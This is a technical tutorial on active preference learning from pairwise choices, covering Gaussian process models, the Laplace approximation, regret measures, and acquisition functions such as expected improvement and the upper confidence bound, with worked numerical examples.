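# Exploration and exploitation in learning a person's valuation function from their choices

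## The problem: deciding what to show someone whose preferences are unknown

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses a person's choices to estimate how much they value things. In its active form, the system also decides which choices to offer. It shows the person two options, records which one they prefer, and uses the answer to pick the next two. The system can explore by showing options unlike any the person has seen, or exploit by showing variations on options they have already chosen. People tire of questions quickly, so each question used to explore leaves one fewer to exploit.

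*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) introduces the problem with a computer graphics artist who wants a particular surface material. His renderer has parameters such as "specularity" and "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", which interact in ways he can't work out. When he makes the surface less shiny, it becomes too dark, and when he fixes the darkness, the specularity looks wrong again. He would recognise the right material if he saw it, but he can't say which parameter values produce it.

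Text prompts have since replaced sliders in much image work, but the difficulty remains. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who wants an image generator to reproduce the street she grew up in. After several rounds of prompting, the picture is close, but more words don't help. She can still tell when a new picture is closer to the one in her mind. The researchers allow about 50 questions to close the gap, and Brochu and colleagues thought that asking more than that would make a real application unacceptable.

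### The valuation function and the loop

Suppose each option is described by a few numbers, such as slider positions, and let $X$ be the set of all options. The valuation function $f$ gives each option $x$ in $X$ a number $f(x)$, which is higher the more the person values that option. Other authors call $f$ the utility, latent or reward function. Nobody can observe $f$ directly. The goal is to find $x^*$, the option where $f$ is highest.

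A query is a set of options, usually two, from which the person picks the one they prefer. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives a compact version of the usual assumption about how they pick. The person compares two noisy impressions, and prefers $x$ to $x'$ when

$$f(x) + \varepsilon > f(x') + \varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent random errors with the same normal distribution. They will therefore almost always get an easy comparison right, and a very close one right only a little more than half the time.

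A person may not have a valuation function. For a finite set of options, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) states that one exists if and only if the person's preferences meet two conditions. The person must never prefer $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ to $x$, and if $x$ is no better than $z$, and $z$ no better than $y$, then $x$ must be no better than $y$. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their minds about what they want partway through a series of choices. Most methods treat these inconsistencies as noise, which is convenient but may sometimes be wrong.

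Given a valuation function, the learning loop has four steps:

1. Show the person a query.
2. Record which option they pick.
3. Update a model of $f$ with the new choice. Brochu and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every option an estimated value and an uncertainty.
4. Score the possible next queries with an acquisition function, a formula built from those estimates and uncertainties. The query with the highest score goes to step 1.

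Researchers call this preferential Bayesian optimisation when the aim is to find the person's most valued option. The loop needs a starting point, and the artist's tool used the same first four queries for everyone.

### Why ask for choices and not ratings

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation works with numbers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews robot-tuning work in which each experiment returns a numerical measure of performance. A person could also supply numbers by rating each material from 1 to 10.

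The problem with ratings is that a person's scale shifts as they go. Someone rating the first item doesn't know what is coming, so they have little idea what a 7 should mean. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, collect evidence of this shift from judging panels. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average, in fields of only 10 or 20. An active learning loop would be especially prone to this drift because its later options are supposed to be better than its earlier ones, and the person's standards are likely to rise with them.

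Comparing also seems to be a different mental task from scoring, and an easier one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes seven tasks given to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave numerical answers, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, including 6% against 18% for the areas of circles and 17% against 46% for distances between cities. The gap was much smaller on the two tasks closest to judging taste, with 29% against 31% for advertising taglines and 22% against 27% for the relevance of search results. Those two tasks have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement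 among participants. The workers who compared items finished sooner on every task, though probably partly because they gave one answer per pair instead of one per item.

Later studies mostly find that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings using both methods. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the counts were equalised. Because the study measured agreement between experts, it is only indirect evidence of how consistent one person's choices are.

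The evidence on effort is more mixed. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people tuned news summaries or photo colours through six interfaces. Those who chose between two results spent less time per item, and stopped after fewer rounds, than those who rated one result at a time. These two interfaces used different optimisation algorithms, so some of the saving in rounds could come from the algorithm, even though the researchers benchmarked the algorithms against each other. In a test with eight participants, reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing was not significantly faster than rating, since reading two captions takes about twice as long as reading one. The saving is probably largest for things a person can take in at a glance, like the artist's materials.

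Each choice carries little information. A rating from 0 to 100 could in principle carry between six and seven bits. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the system can already predict the answer, it learns almost nothing from asking.

Choices also never reveal absolute values. Adding 10 to every value of $f$ would leave the person's choices unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish someone who loves their favourite option from someone who merely dislikes it least. If the person never made mistakes, their choices could reveal only the order of the options, since, as Benavoli and Azzimonti note, any transformation that preserves this order fits the data equally well. Mistakes provide more information because how often a person wavers between two options gives some indication of how far apart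 their values are.

How much this matters depends on the goal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only such comparisons between a language model's responses can systematically recover the model people would most prefer. Picking that model means weighing improvements against each other, such as a corrected factual error on one prompt against better style on another, which requires knowing how strongly people care about each. The artist's problem is easier because he wants only one material, and his favorite is the same however strongly he prefers it to the others.

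### One slider, two peaks

The model in step 3 gives every option $x$ an estimated value, the posterior mean $\mu(x)$, and an uncertainty, the posterior standard deviation $s(x)$. Exploitation means showing options with high $\mu(x)$, or close variations on them, and exploration means showing options with high $s(x)$. A system that did only one of these would do badly, as an example with a single slider shows.

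Valuation functions can have several peaks even along one dimension. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the example of someone with three favourite room temperatures, for exercising, working and relaxing. Take something simpler: a slider from 0 to 1, with a modest peak at 0.3 and the true best setting at 0.8. For concreteness, let

$$f(x) = 0.6\,e^{-(x-0.3)^2/(2\cdot 0.1^2)} + e^{-(x-0.8)^2/(2\cdot 0.06^2)},$$

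so that the lower peak has value 0.6 and the higher one has value 1. Suppose also that the person answers without error. The table follows a system that exploits for a while and then explores once.

| Question | Settings shown | Their true values | Person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.36 and 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.36 and 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.30 | 0.53 and 0.60 | 0.30 |
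| 4 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.60 and 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 and 0.75 | 0.60 and 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.71 and 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.80 and 0.85 | 1.00 and 0.71 | 0.80 |

After question 4, the incumbent (the option with the highest estimated value among those shown so far) is 0.30. A purely exploiting system would never move away from it. The system would try 0.29 and 0.31, the person would keep picking 0.30, and each answer would seem to confirm that 0.30 is best. Only settings between about 0.74 and 0.86 are better, and the system can't reach them through a series of small improvements.

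Question 5 is the exploratory one. It tests the middle of the largest stretch the person hasn't seen, from 0.5 to 1. Its success is partly luck, because the person would have preferred 0.30 to a probe at 0.65, and the system would then have had to decide whether to try again.

A purely exploring system, by contrast, keeps asking about the whole slider even after the answers have made most of it look unpromising. About seven eighths of the slider is no better than the lower peak, so most of the settings the person sees are ones they will never want. And if every question shows two new settings, seven questions yield seven winners that have never been compared with each other, so the system has to show some of them again to rank them.

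### Two ways of counting the cost

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two measures of failure. Simple regret is how much worse the finally recommended option is than the best one. If the system would recommend $\hat{x}_n$ after $n$ questions, its simple regret is

$$r_n = f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_n).$$

Cumulative regret is the total shortfall from the best option, added up over everything shown along the way. Their setting has one option per round. With two options per question, $x_t$ and $x'_t$, the sum becomes

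$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[(f(x^*) - f(x_t)) + (f(x^*) - f(x'_t))\big].$$

In the slider example, the system in the table finishes with a simple regret of 0 and a cumulative regret of about 5.7. The pure exploiter's simple regret stays at 0.4 however long it continues, and its cumulative regret after seven questions is about 6.8. Showing seven pairs spread evenly over the slider would give a cumulative regret of about 10.

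The right measure depends on how much it harms the person to be shown a bad option. Bubeck and colleagues contrast trials of a treatment for a severe disease, where every patient given the wrong treatment is harmed, with tests of face creams, where only the cream that is finally sold matters. The artist's case is close to the face creams, since he only has to glance at a bad material. The search for the best avocado toast recipe in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) is somewhere in between, because someone has to eat the toast for every comparison.

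The two measures can conflict. For a finite list of options with numerical rewards, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the tighter the guarantee on a strategy's cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. Reducing simple regret at the fastest possible rate requires trying every option, including the bad ones, a number of times proportional to $n$, while keeping cumulative regret low means trying the bad ones only about $\log n$ times. These results apply to long runs. For small or moderate $n$, they found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret could also have lower simple regret, and a budget of 50 questions is probably closer to that situation.

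Neither measure penalises a system for being wrong about options it neither shows nor recommends. The system in the table has learned almost nothing about settings below 0.2, which is fine for finding the best setting. If the goal is instead to learn the whole valuation function, so as to predict the person's choice between any two settings, the system should ask different questions.

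## From choices to estimates with uncertainty: the Gaussian process model

Step 3 of the loop turns a short list of picks into an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$ for every option, including options the person has never seen. The usual model comes from Chu and Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), and Brochu and colleagues used it in the artist's tool. The model combines an assumption about how people choose with an assumption about what valuation functions tend to look like.

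### From values to choices

As before, the person compares two noisy impressions, $u(x) = f(x) + e$ for each option $x$, where the error $e$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with variance $2\sigma^2$, so the probability that they pick $r$ over $c$ is

$$P(r \succ c) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(r) - f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is the probit model, which psychologists know as the Thurstone-Mosteller law of comparative judgement. With $\sigma = 1$, the person picks the better option 53% of the time if the values differ by 0.1, 76% if they differ by 1, and 98% if they differ by 3.

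If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, which is a lopsided bell curve, the probability becomes

$$P(r \succ c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(r) - f(c))}}.$$

This logistic version is the Bradley-Terry model. When the logistic and probit curves are scaled to agree on pairs of nearly equal value, they still differ on pairs where one option is much better. Where the probit model predicts that the person will pick the worse option about once in 1,150 questions, the logistic model predicts about once in 150. A stray click on an obviously worse option therefore distorts the estimate of $f$ more under the probit model.

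Difficult comparisons can be modeled with noise or with a just noticeable difference $\delta$. In the second model, which Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe, the person prefers $r$ to $c$ only if $f(r) > f(c) + \delta$, and can't tell them apart if their values differ by at most $\delta$. An interface with a "can't tell" button could use this model, and each press would constrain the two values to within $\delta$ of each other.

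### What the model assumes before the first question

The second assumption is a prior, a probability distribution over valuation functions that describes which ones are plausible before the person has answered anything. Chu and Ghahramani use a Gaussian process, under which the values of $f$ at any finite list of options have a joint normal distribution. The mean is usually 0 everywhere. The kernel $k(x, x')$ supplies the covariance between the values of $x$ and $x'$, and a common choice is

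$$k(x, x') = \sigma_k^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $f$ at any one option, and $\ell_i$ is the length scale of slider $i$, which determines how far apart two settings of that slider can be before the correlation between their values fades. A slider that hardly affects the person's preferences should have a long length scale.

On the single slider from 0 to 1, with a length scale of 0.1, the values at two settings 0.05 apart have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.2, and 0.01 at 0.3. A choice involving 0.20 therefore affects the estimate at 0.30 a good deal, and the estimate at 0.50 hardly at all. Far from every option the person has seen, $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ return to 0 and $\sigma_k$, their values before the first question.

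The kernel also lets the system predict choices it has never asked about. Benavoli and Azzimonti return to their simulated person, Alice, with her three favourite room temperatures, and give a model her answers to 19 questions about whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. None of the questions includes 18 degrees. With a length scale of 1.5 degrees, the model's prediction of whether she prefers 20 to 18 is uncertain. After 40 comparisons, the model gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20, even though she has never compared the two directly.

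### One answer, worked through

Bayes' rule combines the two assumptions. After $m$ questions, in which the person picked $r_k$ over $c_k$, the posterior distribution is

$$p(f \mid \text{choices}) \propto p(f) \prod_{k=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\frac{f(r_k) - f(c_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

In the smallest case, a person chooses once between two options. Suppose the options' values, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the person judges the difference between them with noise of variance 1 (so $\sigma^2 = 1/2$ for each option). The person picks the first option.

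The difference $f_1 - f_2$ has variance 2, and adding the noise makes it 3. The person picks the first option exactly when this noisy difference is positive. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, use this fact to derive an exact formula for the new estimate at any option $x$, given a Gaussian model and one more choice:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),\, f_1 - f_2]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f_1 - f_2] + 1}}.$$

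Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $\tau$ is the expected difference divided by the same square root. Before the first question, $\tau = 0$, which makes the first fraction 0.798. The covariance is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, so their estimates become $0.798/\sqrt{3} = 0.46$ and $-0.46$.

The variances follow from a formula in Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama's *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023). When $\tau = 0$, the variance of any quantity $q$ falls by

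$$\frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[q,\, f_1 - f_2]^2}{\mathrm{Var}[f_1 - f_2] + 1}.$$

| Quantity | Mean before | Mean after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (picked) | 0 | +0.46 | 1 | 0.79 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.79 |
| $f_1 - f_2$ | 0 | +0.92 | 2 | 1.15 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row doesn't change because the sum has no covariance with the difference. Choices give information only about differences between values, not their overall level, so the row wouldn't change even if the person answered the same question a thousand times. The system would eventually learn the difference exactly, but each value is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance could never fall below 0.5.

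Comparing more options lowers this floor. If every difference among ten independent options were known, the variance of each option's value would be 0.1. Under the prior, values scatter around 0, so the average of ten values is probably close to 0. The extra certainty about the level comes from the prior, not from the person's choices.

### The same update on the slider

Question 1 in the slider example compared 0.20 with 0.50, and the person picked 0.20. At a length scale of 0.1 those two settings are almost independent, so the update is nearly the one above. The kernel spreads it to the rest of the slider:

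| Setting | $\mu(x)$ | $s(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 (picked) | +0.46 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | +0.22 | 0.98 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 (rejected) | −0.46 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The estimated value rises for settings near the winner and falls for settings near the loser. It does not change at the midpoint between them, 0.35, and barely changes at 0.80, the true best setting.

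The uncertainty at 0.20 has fallen only from 1 to 0.89, although the person picked that setting. Comparing two close settings reduces uncertainty even less. If the first question had compared 0.30 with 0.35, the answer would have moved each estimate by only 0.08, and repeating the question endlessly would leave each variance at 0.94 or more. Takeno and colleagues also note that a comparison hardly lowers the variance at the options compared.

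$s(x)$ is a worse guide to exploration than it seems, because part of it is uncertainty about the overall level of the valuation function, which no choice can remove and which doesn't affect which option is best. Finding the best option requires reducing uncertainty about the differences between options, but an acquisition function that uses only $s(x)$ mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Why the posterior isn't Gaussian

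If the person gave numerical ratings with normal errors, the posterior would be another Gaussian process, with exact formulas for $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$. Each choice instead multiplies the bell-shaped prior by a factor of $\Phi$, which suppresses the functions that disagree with the choice and leaves the others almost unchanged. This makes the posterior lopsided, so it is no longer a Gaussian process and the exact formulas don't apply.

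Chu and Ghahramani deal with this using the Laplace approximation, which replaces the lopsided distribution with a normal one centred on its peak:

1. Find the most probable values of $f$ at the options shown, $f_{\text{MAP}}$. These minimise

$$S(f) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

where $z_k$ is the scaled difference inside $\Phi$ for question $k$, and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the options shown. The first term penalises disagreement with the choices and the second penalises functions that were implausible to begin with. $S$ is convex, so there is only one minimum.

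2. Measure how sharply the first term curves at that point. If $\Lambda$ is its matrix of second derivatives, the approximating normal distribution has covariance $(K^{-1} + \Lambda)^{-1}$.

3. Extend the result to any other option $x$, using the vector $k_x$ of kernel values between $x$ and the options shown:

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1} f_{\text{MAP}}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top \Lambda (I + K\Lambda)^{-1} k_x.$$

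Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options shown. This is not a problem for fifty questions, which involve at most 100 options.

In the two-option example, the Laplace approximation gives estimates of ±0.38 and variances of 0.77, while the exact values are ±0.46 and 0.79. It gives a 70% probability that the person would make the same choice again, compared with the exact 73%. That seems good enough for most purposes.

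The Laplace approximation gets much worse as the person becomes more reliable. If the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the exact estimates are ±0.56, but Laplace gives ±0.13. The exact probability of the same pick again is 97%, but Laplace gives 69%. The reason is easiest to see with a perfectly reliable person, whose choice removes the half of the prior where $f_2$ is larger than $f_1$. The highest point of what remains is on the cut, where the two values are equal. Laplace centres its approximation there, so its estimates are the same as before the choice.

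### Does the approximation matter?

Brochu and colleagues chose the Laplace approximation because it was simple and fast. They believed that the choice of technique "plays a small role" because people's valuations are so uncertain anyway.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, disagree, and prove that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a Gaussian process conditioned on a set of noisy inequalities, one per choice. One could sample from it by drawing functions and errors at random and keeping only the draws that reproduce every choice. But few draws would reproduce more than a handful of choices, so they use a sampling method that never rejects a draw. In an example with seven comparisons, the Laplace approximation heavily underestimates the mean. Searches that used the exact posterior also did better on six benchmark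 problems.

Takeno and colleagues accept part of this. They object that a related paper by Benavoli and colleagues used unrealistic comparisons to show the approximation's flaws. But Takeno and colleagues' own checks also show that the peak used by the Laplace approximation can lie far from the true mean. They also tried expectation propagation, another Gaussian approximation, which handles the choices one at a time and matches means and variances instead of finding the peak. It got the means right but still gave wrong probabilities for some choices.

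Both sides may be right about different people. Judging from the two-option numbers, Laplace seems to do little harm when answers are noisy, as they would be for an artist comparing two nearly identical materials. It does more harm when the options are so different that the person hardly ever makes a mistake, as in a typical exploratory question. The error matters less in a search, which only needs to rank the best option first, because estimates that are all too small can still be in the right order. It can still affect the search, though, because acquisition functions weigh the size of $\mu(x)$ against $s(x)$.

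Gaussian approximations are still used. Wu and Gardner use one for the answers already collected, and use their exact formula only to predict the effect of the next answer. Their method beat nearly all its rivals on six test functions, but none of those rivals used a skew Gaussian process, so the result doesn't show how much the approximation hurts performance.

### Fitting a length scale to a handful of choices

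So far the length scale and the noise level have been given. In practice someone has to set them, and choices provide little help.

Doubling $\sigma$ and every value of $f$ leaves every choice probability the same, so the choices determine only the ratio between the spread of the values and the noise, and one of the two can be set arbitrarily. Wu and Gardner fix the noise at 1 and fit the spread. Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the spread at 1 in their model of a person who never makes mistakes.

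Chu and Ghahramani fit the length scale by maximum likelihood, which selects the settings that make the observed choices most probable. Brochu and colleagues first used the same method but abandoned it as "unsound due to the scarcity of data".

The slider example shows how bad the problem is. After question 1, the probability of the observed answer is exactly 1/2 under every length scale, so the answer gives no information about the length scale. After question 2, with noise of variance 1 on each difference, the two observed answers together have a probability of 0.238 under a length scale of 0.1 and 0.243 under one of 0.5. The answers barely distinguish the two length scales, and they slightly favour 0.5, which is the wrong one because the peaks in this example are only about a tenth of the slider wide.

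A length scale of 0.5 would badly distort the estimates. Question 1 alone would lower the estimate at 0.80 to −0.24, but the estimate at 0.50, the setting that lost, only to −0.11. This is because the model fits a smooth downward slope from 0.20 to 0.50 and extends it to the right, over the best setting on the slider. If the length scale is too short, each answer affects only nearby settings, and the rest of the slider continues to look unexplored.

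Brochu and colleagues resorted to priors for the kernel's parameters, which they chose using simple heuristics such as how spread out they expected the data to be. Wu and Gardner also put priors on the length scales, and began with four scattered queries for each dimension. That is reasonable when another 100 questions will follow, but for an artist with six sliders and a limit of 50 questions, it would take 24 questions, almost half the total. A sensible guess at the parameters based on earlier users of the same tool would probably be more useful than anything the first few answers could reveal.

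### Wrong noise levels and early confidence

The model can assume too little noise or too much. Suppose it assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 on the difference, when the person's is 1. After one answer, exact inference under that assumption gives a 97% chance that the person would make the same pick again. With the correct standard deviation, the chance is 73%. A system that relied on the 97% figure could stop considering an excellent option after one unlucky comparison.

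Assuming too much noise seems to do less harm. In a case study on a two-dimensional test function, Wu and Gardner's simulated person made no mistakes, but their method chose its queries as if the noise were 1. It therefore avoided showing two options close together, because it predicted that the answer would be uninformative, and placed them on either side of the estimated best option. After 50 queries, its recommendation fell short of the best option by 0.0191, compared with 0.0182 for a rival method that chose its queries as if answers were error-free. The difference is tiny, but it comes from only one function.

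A length scale that is too long or a noise level that is too low makes the model overconfident that unseen or once-rejected options are poor. The acquisition function then gives those options low scores, so they may not be explored. The Laplace approximation can add to this overconfidence. In the two-option example with noise of 0.1, it gives a variance of 0.25 for the difference, while the exact variance is 0.73.

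The mistake is hard to detect once it has happened, because a system that has stopped exploring collects answers only near the incumbent, where its predictions may be good. It is unclear how often this happens with real people. In the experiments by Takeno and colleagues, one method stalled because it exploited too much, but that is indirect evidence, since a method can exploit too much even when its uncertainties are accurate.

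### When one function isn't enough

All of this assumes that a single hidden function ranks every option. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau et al., 2022) drops this assumption and replaces the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ with a learned function $g(x, x')$ of both options. The only constraint on $g$ is that its sign must change when the options are swapped. It can therefore represent circular preferences, which the standard model can only account for as noise.

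Such cycles needn't be mistakes. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that Alice might judge some pairs of temperatures by how well they suit exercise and others by how well they suit relaxing, and two consistent valuation functions can produce inconsistent choices between them. (Someone whose preferences change partway through raises a separate problem.)

The more flexible model has drawbacks for a search. A person whose preferences go in a circle may have no best option to find. Because the model doesn't assume a consistent ranking, it also has to learn any consistency in the person's preferences from their answers, and Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that this takes a lot of data. With only 50 answers, it is probably better to assume one ranking, even if the person sometimes departs from it.

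## Rules that weigh estimated value against uncertainty

Step 4 of the loop can use any of the six acquisition functions below. Researchers developed them for experiments that return a number, so each function scores one option at a time. The simplest way to use them with choices is to show the person the highest-scoring option beside the incumbent, though a system can also choose both options together.

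Suppose the incumbent's estimated value, $\mu_{\max}$, is 1.0, and the system can show one of three other options. Option A is a close variation on the incumbent, with an estimated value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Option B comes from a region the person has hardly seen, with an estimate of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 1.0. Option C comes from another such region where the early signs are bad, with an estimate of −1.0 and an uncertainty of 1.2. The rules disagree about which to show:

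| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.00 | A |
| Maximum variance | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.44 | C |
| Probability of improvement | 0.309 | 0.212 | 0.048 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.024 | B |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.40 | B |
| Thompson sampling (chance of selection) | 24% | 20% | 4% | random |

### Value alone or uncertainty alone

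The posterior mean rule shows the option with the highest $\mu(x)$, which is pure exploitation. Here it chooses A, whose estimate of 0.9 is the highest. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) call this rule "too greedy too soon" in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* because it tends to get stuck on minor peaks, as the exploiting system on the slider did at 0.30.

The maximum variance rule shows the option with the highest $s^2(x)$. It comes from experimental design and active learning, where the aim is usually to learn a whole function. It chooses C, even though C has only a 5% chance of beating the incumbent under the model.

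If a rule always tests the option with the highest variance, numerical results don't affect what it tests next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) points out that a Gaussian process's variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, so a researcher could plan the entire series before taking the first one. Choices are slightly different, because a surprising answer reduces the variance more than an expected one. But the rule still doesn't take into account whether the person seems to like the region being explored.

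### The probability of improvement

In 1964 Harold Kushner proposed choosing the option most likely to beat the incumbent. If $f(x)$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, that probability is

$$PI(x) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu(x) - \mu_{\max}}{s(x)}.$$

Option A's estimated value is half a standard deviation below the incumbent's, which gives A a 31% chance of being better. Option B has a 21% chance. A rule that picks the option most likely to beat the incumbent therefore chooses A, but it doesn't account for the size of the improvement. When A is better than the incumbent, it is better by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.57 for B.

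To remedy this, Kushner required an improvement of at least some margin $\xi$, which changes the formula to $\Phi\big((\mu(x) - \mu_{\max} - \xi)/s(x)\big)$. He recommended starting with a large margin and shrinking it towards zero. In the example, any margin from 0.075 to 5.2 makes the rule choose B. The tutorial by Brochu and colleagues quotes a warning from Donald Jones that the method is "extremely sensitive to the choice of the target". If the margin is too small, the system searches almost exhaustively around the incumbent before looking elsewhere, and if it is too large, it is slow to refine promising options. For judgements of appearance, a natural choice of margin is the smallest difference the person can notice.

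Probability of improvement can also prefer an option with both a lower estimated value and less uncertainty. Suppose the incumbent's value is 1, one option has an estimate of 1.1 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The first has a 98% chance of beating the incumbent and the second has an 84% chance, so the rule picks the first. This happens because extra uncertainty lowers the probability of improvement when an option's estimate is already above the incumbent's. De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019) show in *Greed is Good* that expected improvement and the upper confidence bound never prefer an option that is lower in both estimated value and uncertainty.

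### Expected improvement

Expected improvement multiplies the chance of an improvement by its average size. Jonas Močkus proposed it in the 1970s as a substitute for planning several questions ahead, which takes more computation. The improvement is $\max(0, f(x) - \mu_{\max})$, so an option worse than the incumbent counts as zero, not as a loss. This makes sense when the person can always keep the incumbent.

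To find the average, write $f(x) = \mu + s z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The improvement is positive when $z > -d$, so

$$EI(x) = \int_{-d}^{\infty} (\mu - \mu_{\max} + s z)\,\phi(z)\,dz.$$

This splits into two integrals. The first is $(\mu - \mu_{\max})$ times the probability that $z > -d$, which is $\Phi(d)$. For the second, the derivative of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\phi(z)$, so the integral of $z\phi(z)$ from $-d$ to infinity is $\phi(-d)$, which equals $\phi(d)$. The result is

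$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - \mu_{\max})\,\Phi(d) + s(x)\,\phi(d),$$

with $EI(x) = 0$ when $s(x) = 0$ and the option's estimate is no higher than the incumbent's. For the three options:

- A has $d = -0.5$, so $EI = -0.1 \times 0.309 + 0.2 \times 0.352 = 0.040$.
- B has $d = -0.8$, so $EI = -0.8 \times 0.212 + 1.0 \times 0.290 = 0.120$.
- C has $d = -1.67$, so $EI = -2.0 \times 0.048 + 1.2 \times 0.099 = 0.024$.

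B wins because it has a reasonable chance of an improvement, and its improvements would be large on average. C's improvements would be nearly as large, averaging 0.50, but are less than a quarter as likely.

In their 2007 paper, Brochu and colleagues print the version of the formula for minimising a function, with $\mu_{\max} - \mu(x)$ in place of $\mu(x) - \mu_{\max}$. It measures how far an option is expected to fall short of the incumbent. In a search for the most valued option, it would give scores of 0.14, 0.92 and 2.02, so the person would be shown C. This is presumably a slip, since the same paper defines improvement as value above the incumbent, and the 2010 tutorial has the correct signs.

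The first term corresponds roughly to exploitation and the second to exploration, and some researchers have put adjustable weights on the two. De Ath and colleagues show that this works properly only when the first term gets between about 19% and half of the total weight. Above that range, the rule can prefer an option because it is less uncertain, and below it, the rule can prefer an option because its estimated value is lower.

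The derivatives of expected improvement describe the trade-off better. They are $\Phi(d)$ with respect to $\mu(x)$ and $\phi(d)$ with respect to $s(x)$, so for small changes, one unit of uncertainty adds as much expected improvement as $\phi(d)/\Phi(d)$ units of estimated value. This ratio is 1.1 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.1 for C, but only 0.06 for an option two standard deviations above the incumbent. Uncertainty matters most, relative to estimated value, for options that look bad, because they are worth showing only if their estimated value is much too low.

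### The upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound sets the exchange rate directly:

$$UCB(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\, s(x).$$

The weight $\kappa$ is how much estimated value the system will give up for one more unit of uncertainty. When $\kappa = 2$, an option's value has only a 2.3% chance, under the model, of exceeding its score, so the rule ranks options by how good they could plausibly be. The idea of adding a bonus for uncertainty goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985, and Cox and John used the equivalent rule for minimisation in 1992.

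The rule chooses A if $\kappa$ is below 0.875, B if $\kappa$ is between 0.875 and 6, and C if $\kappa$ is above 6. When $\kappa$ is zero, it is the same as the posterior mean rule, and as $\kappa$ grows, it approaches the maximum variance rule.

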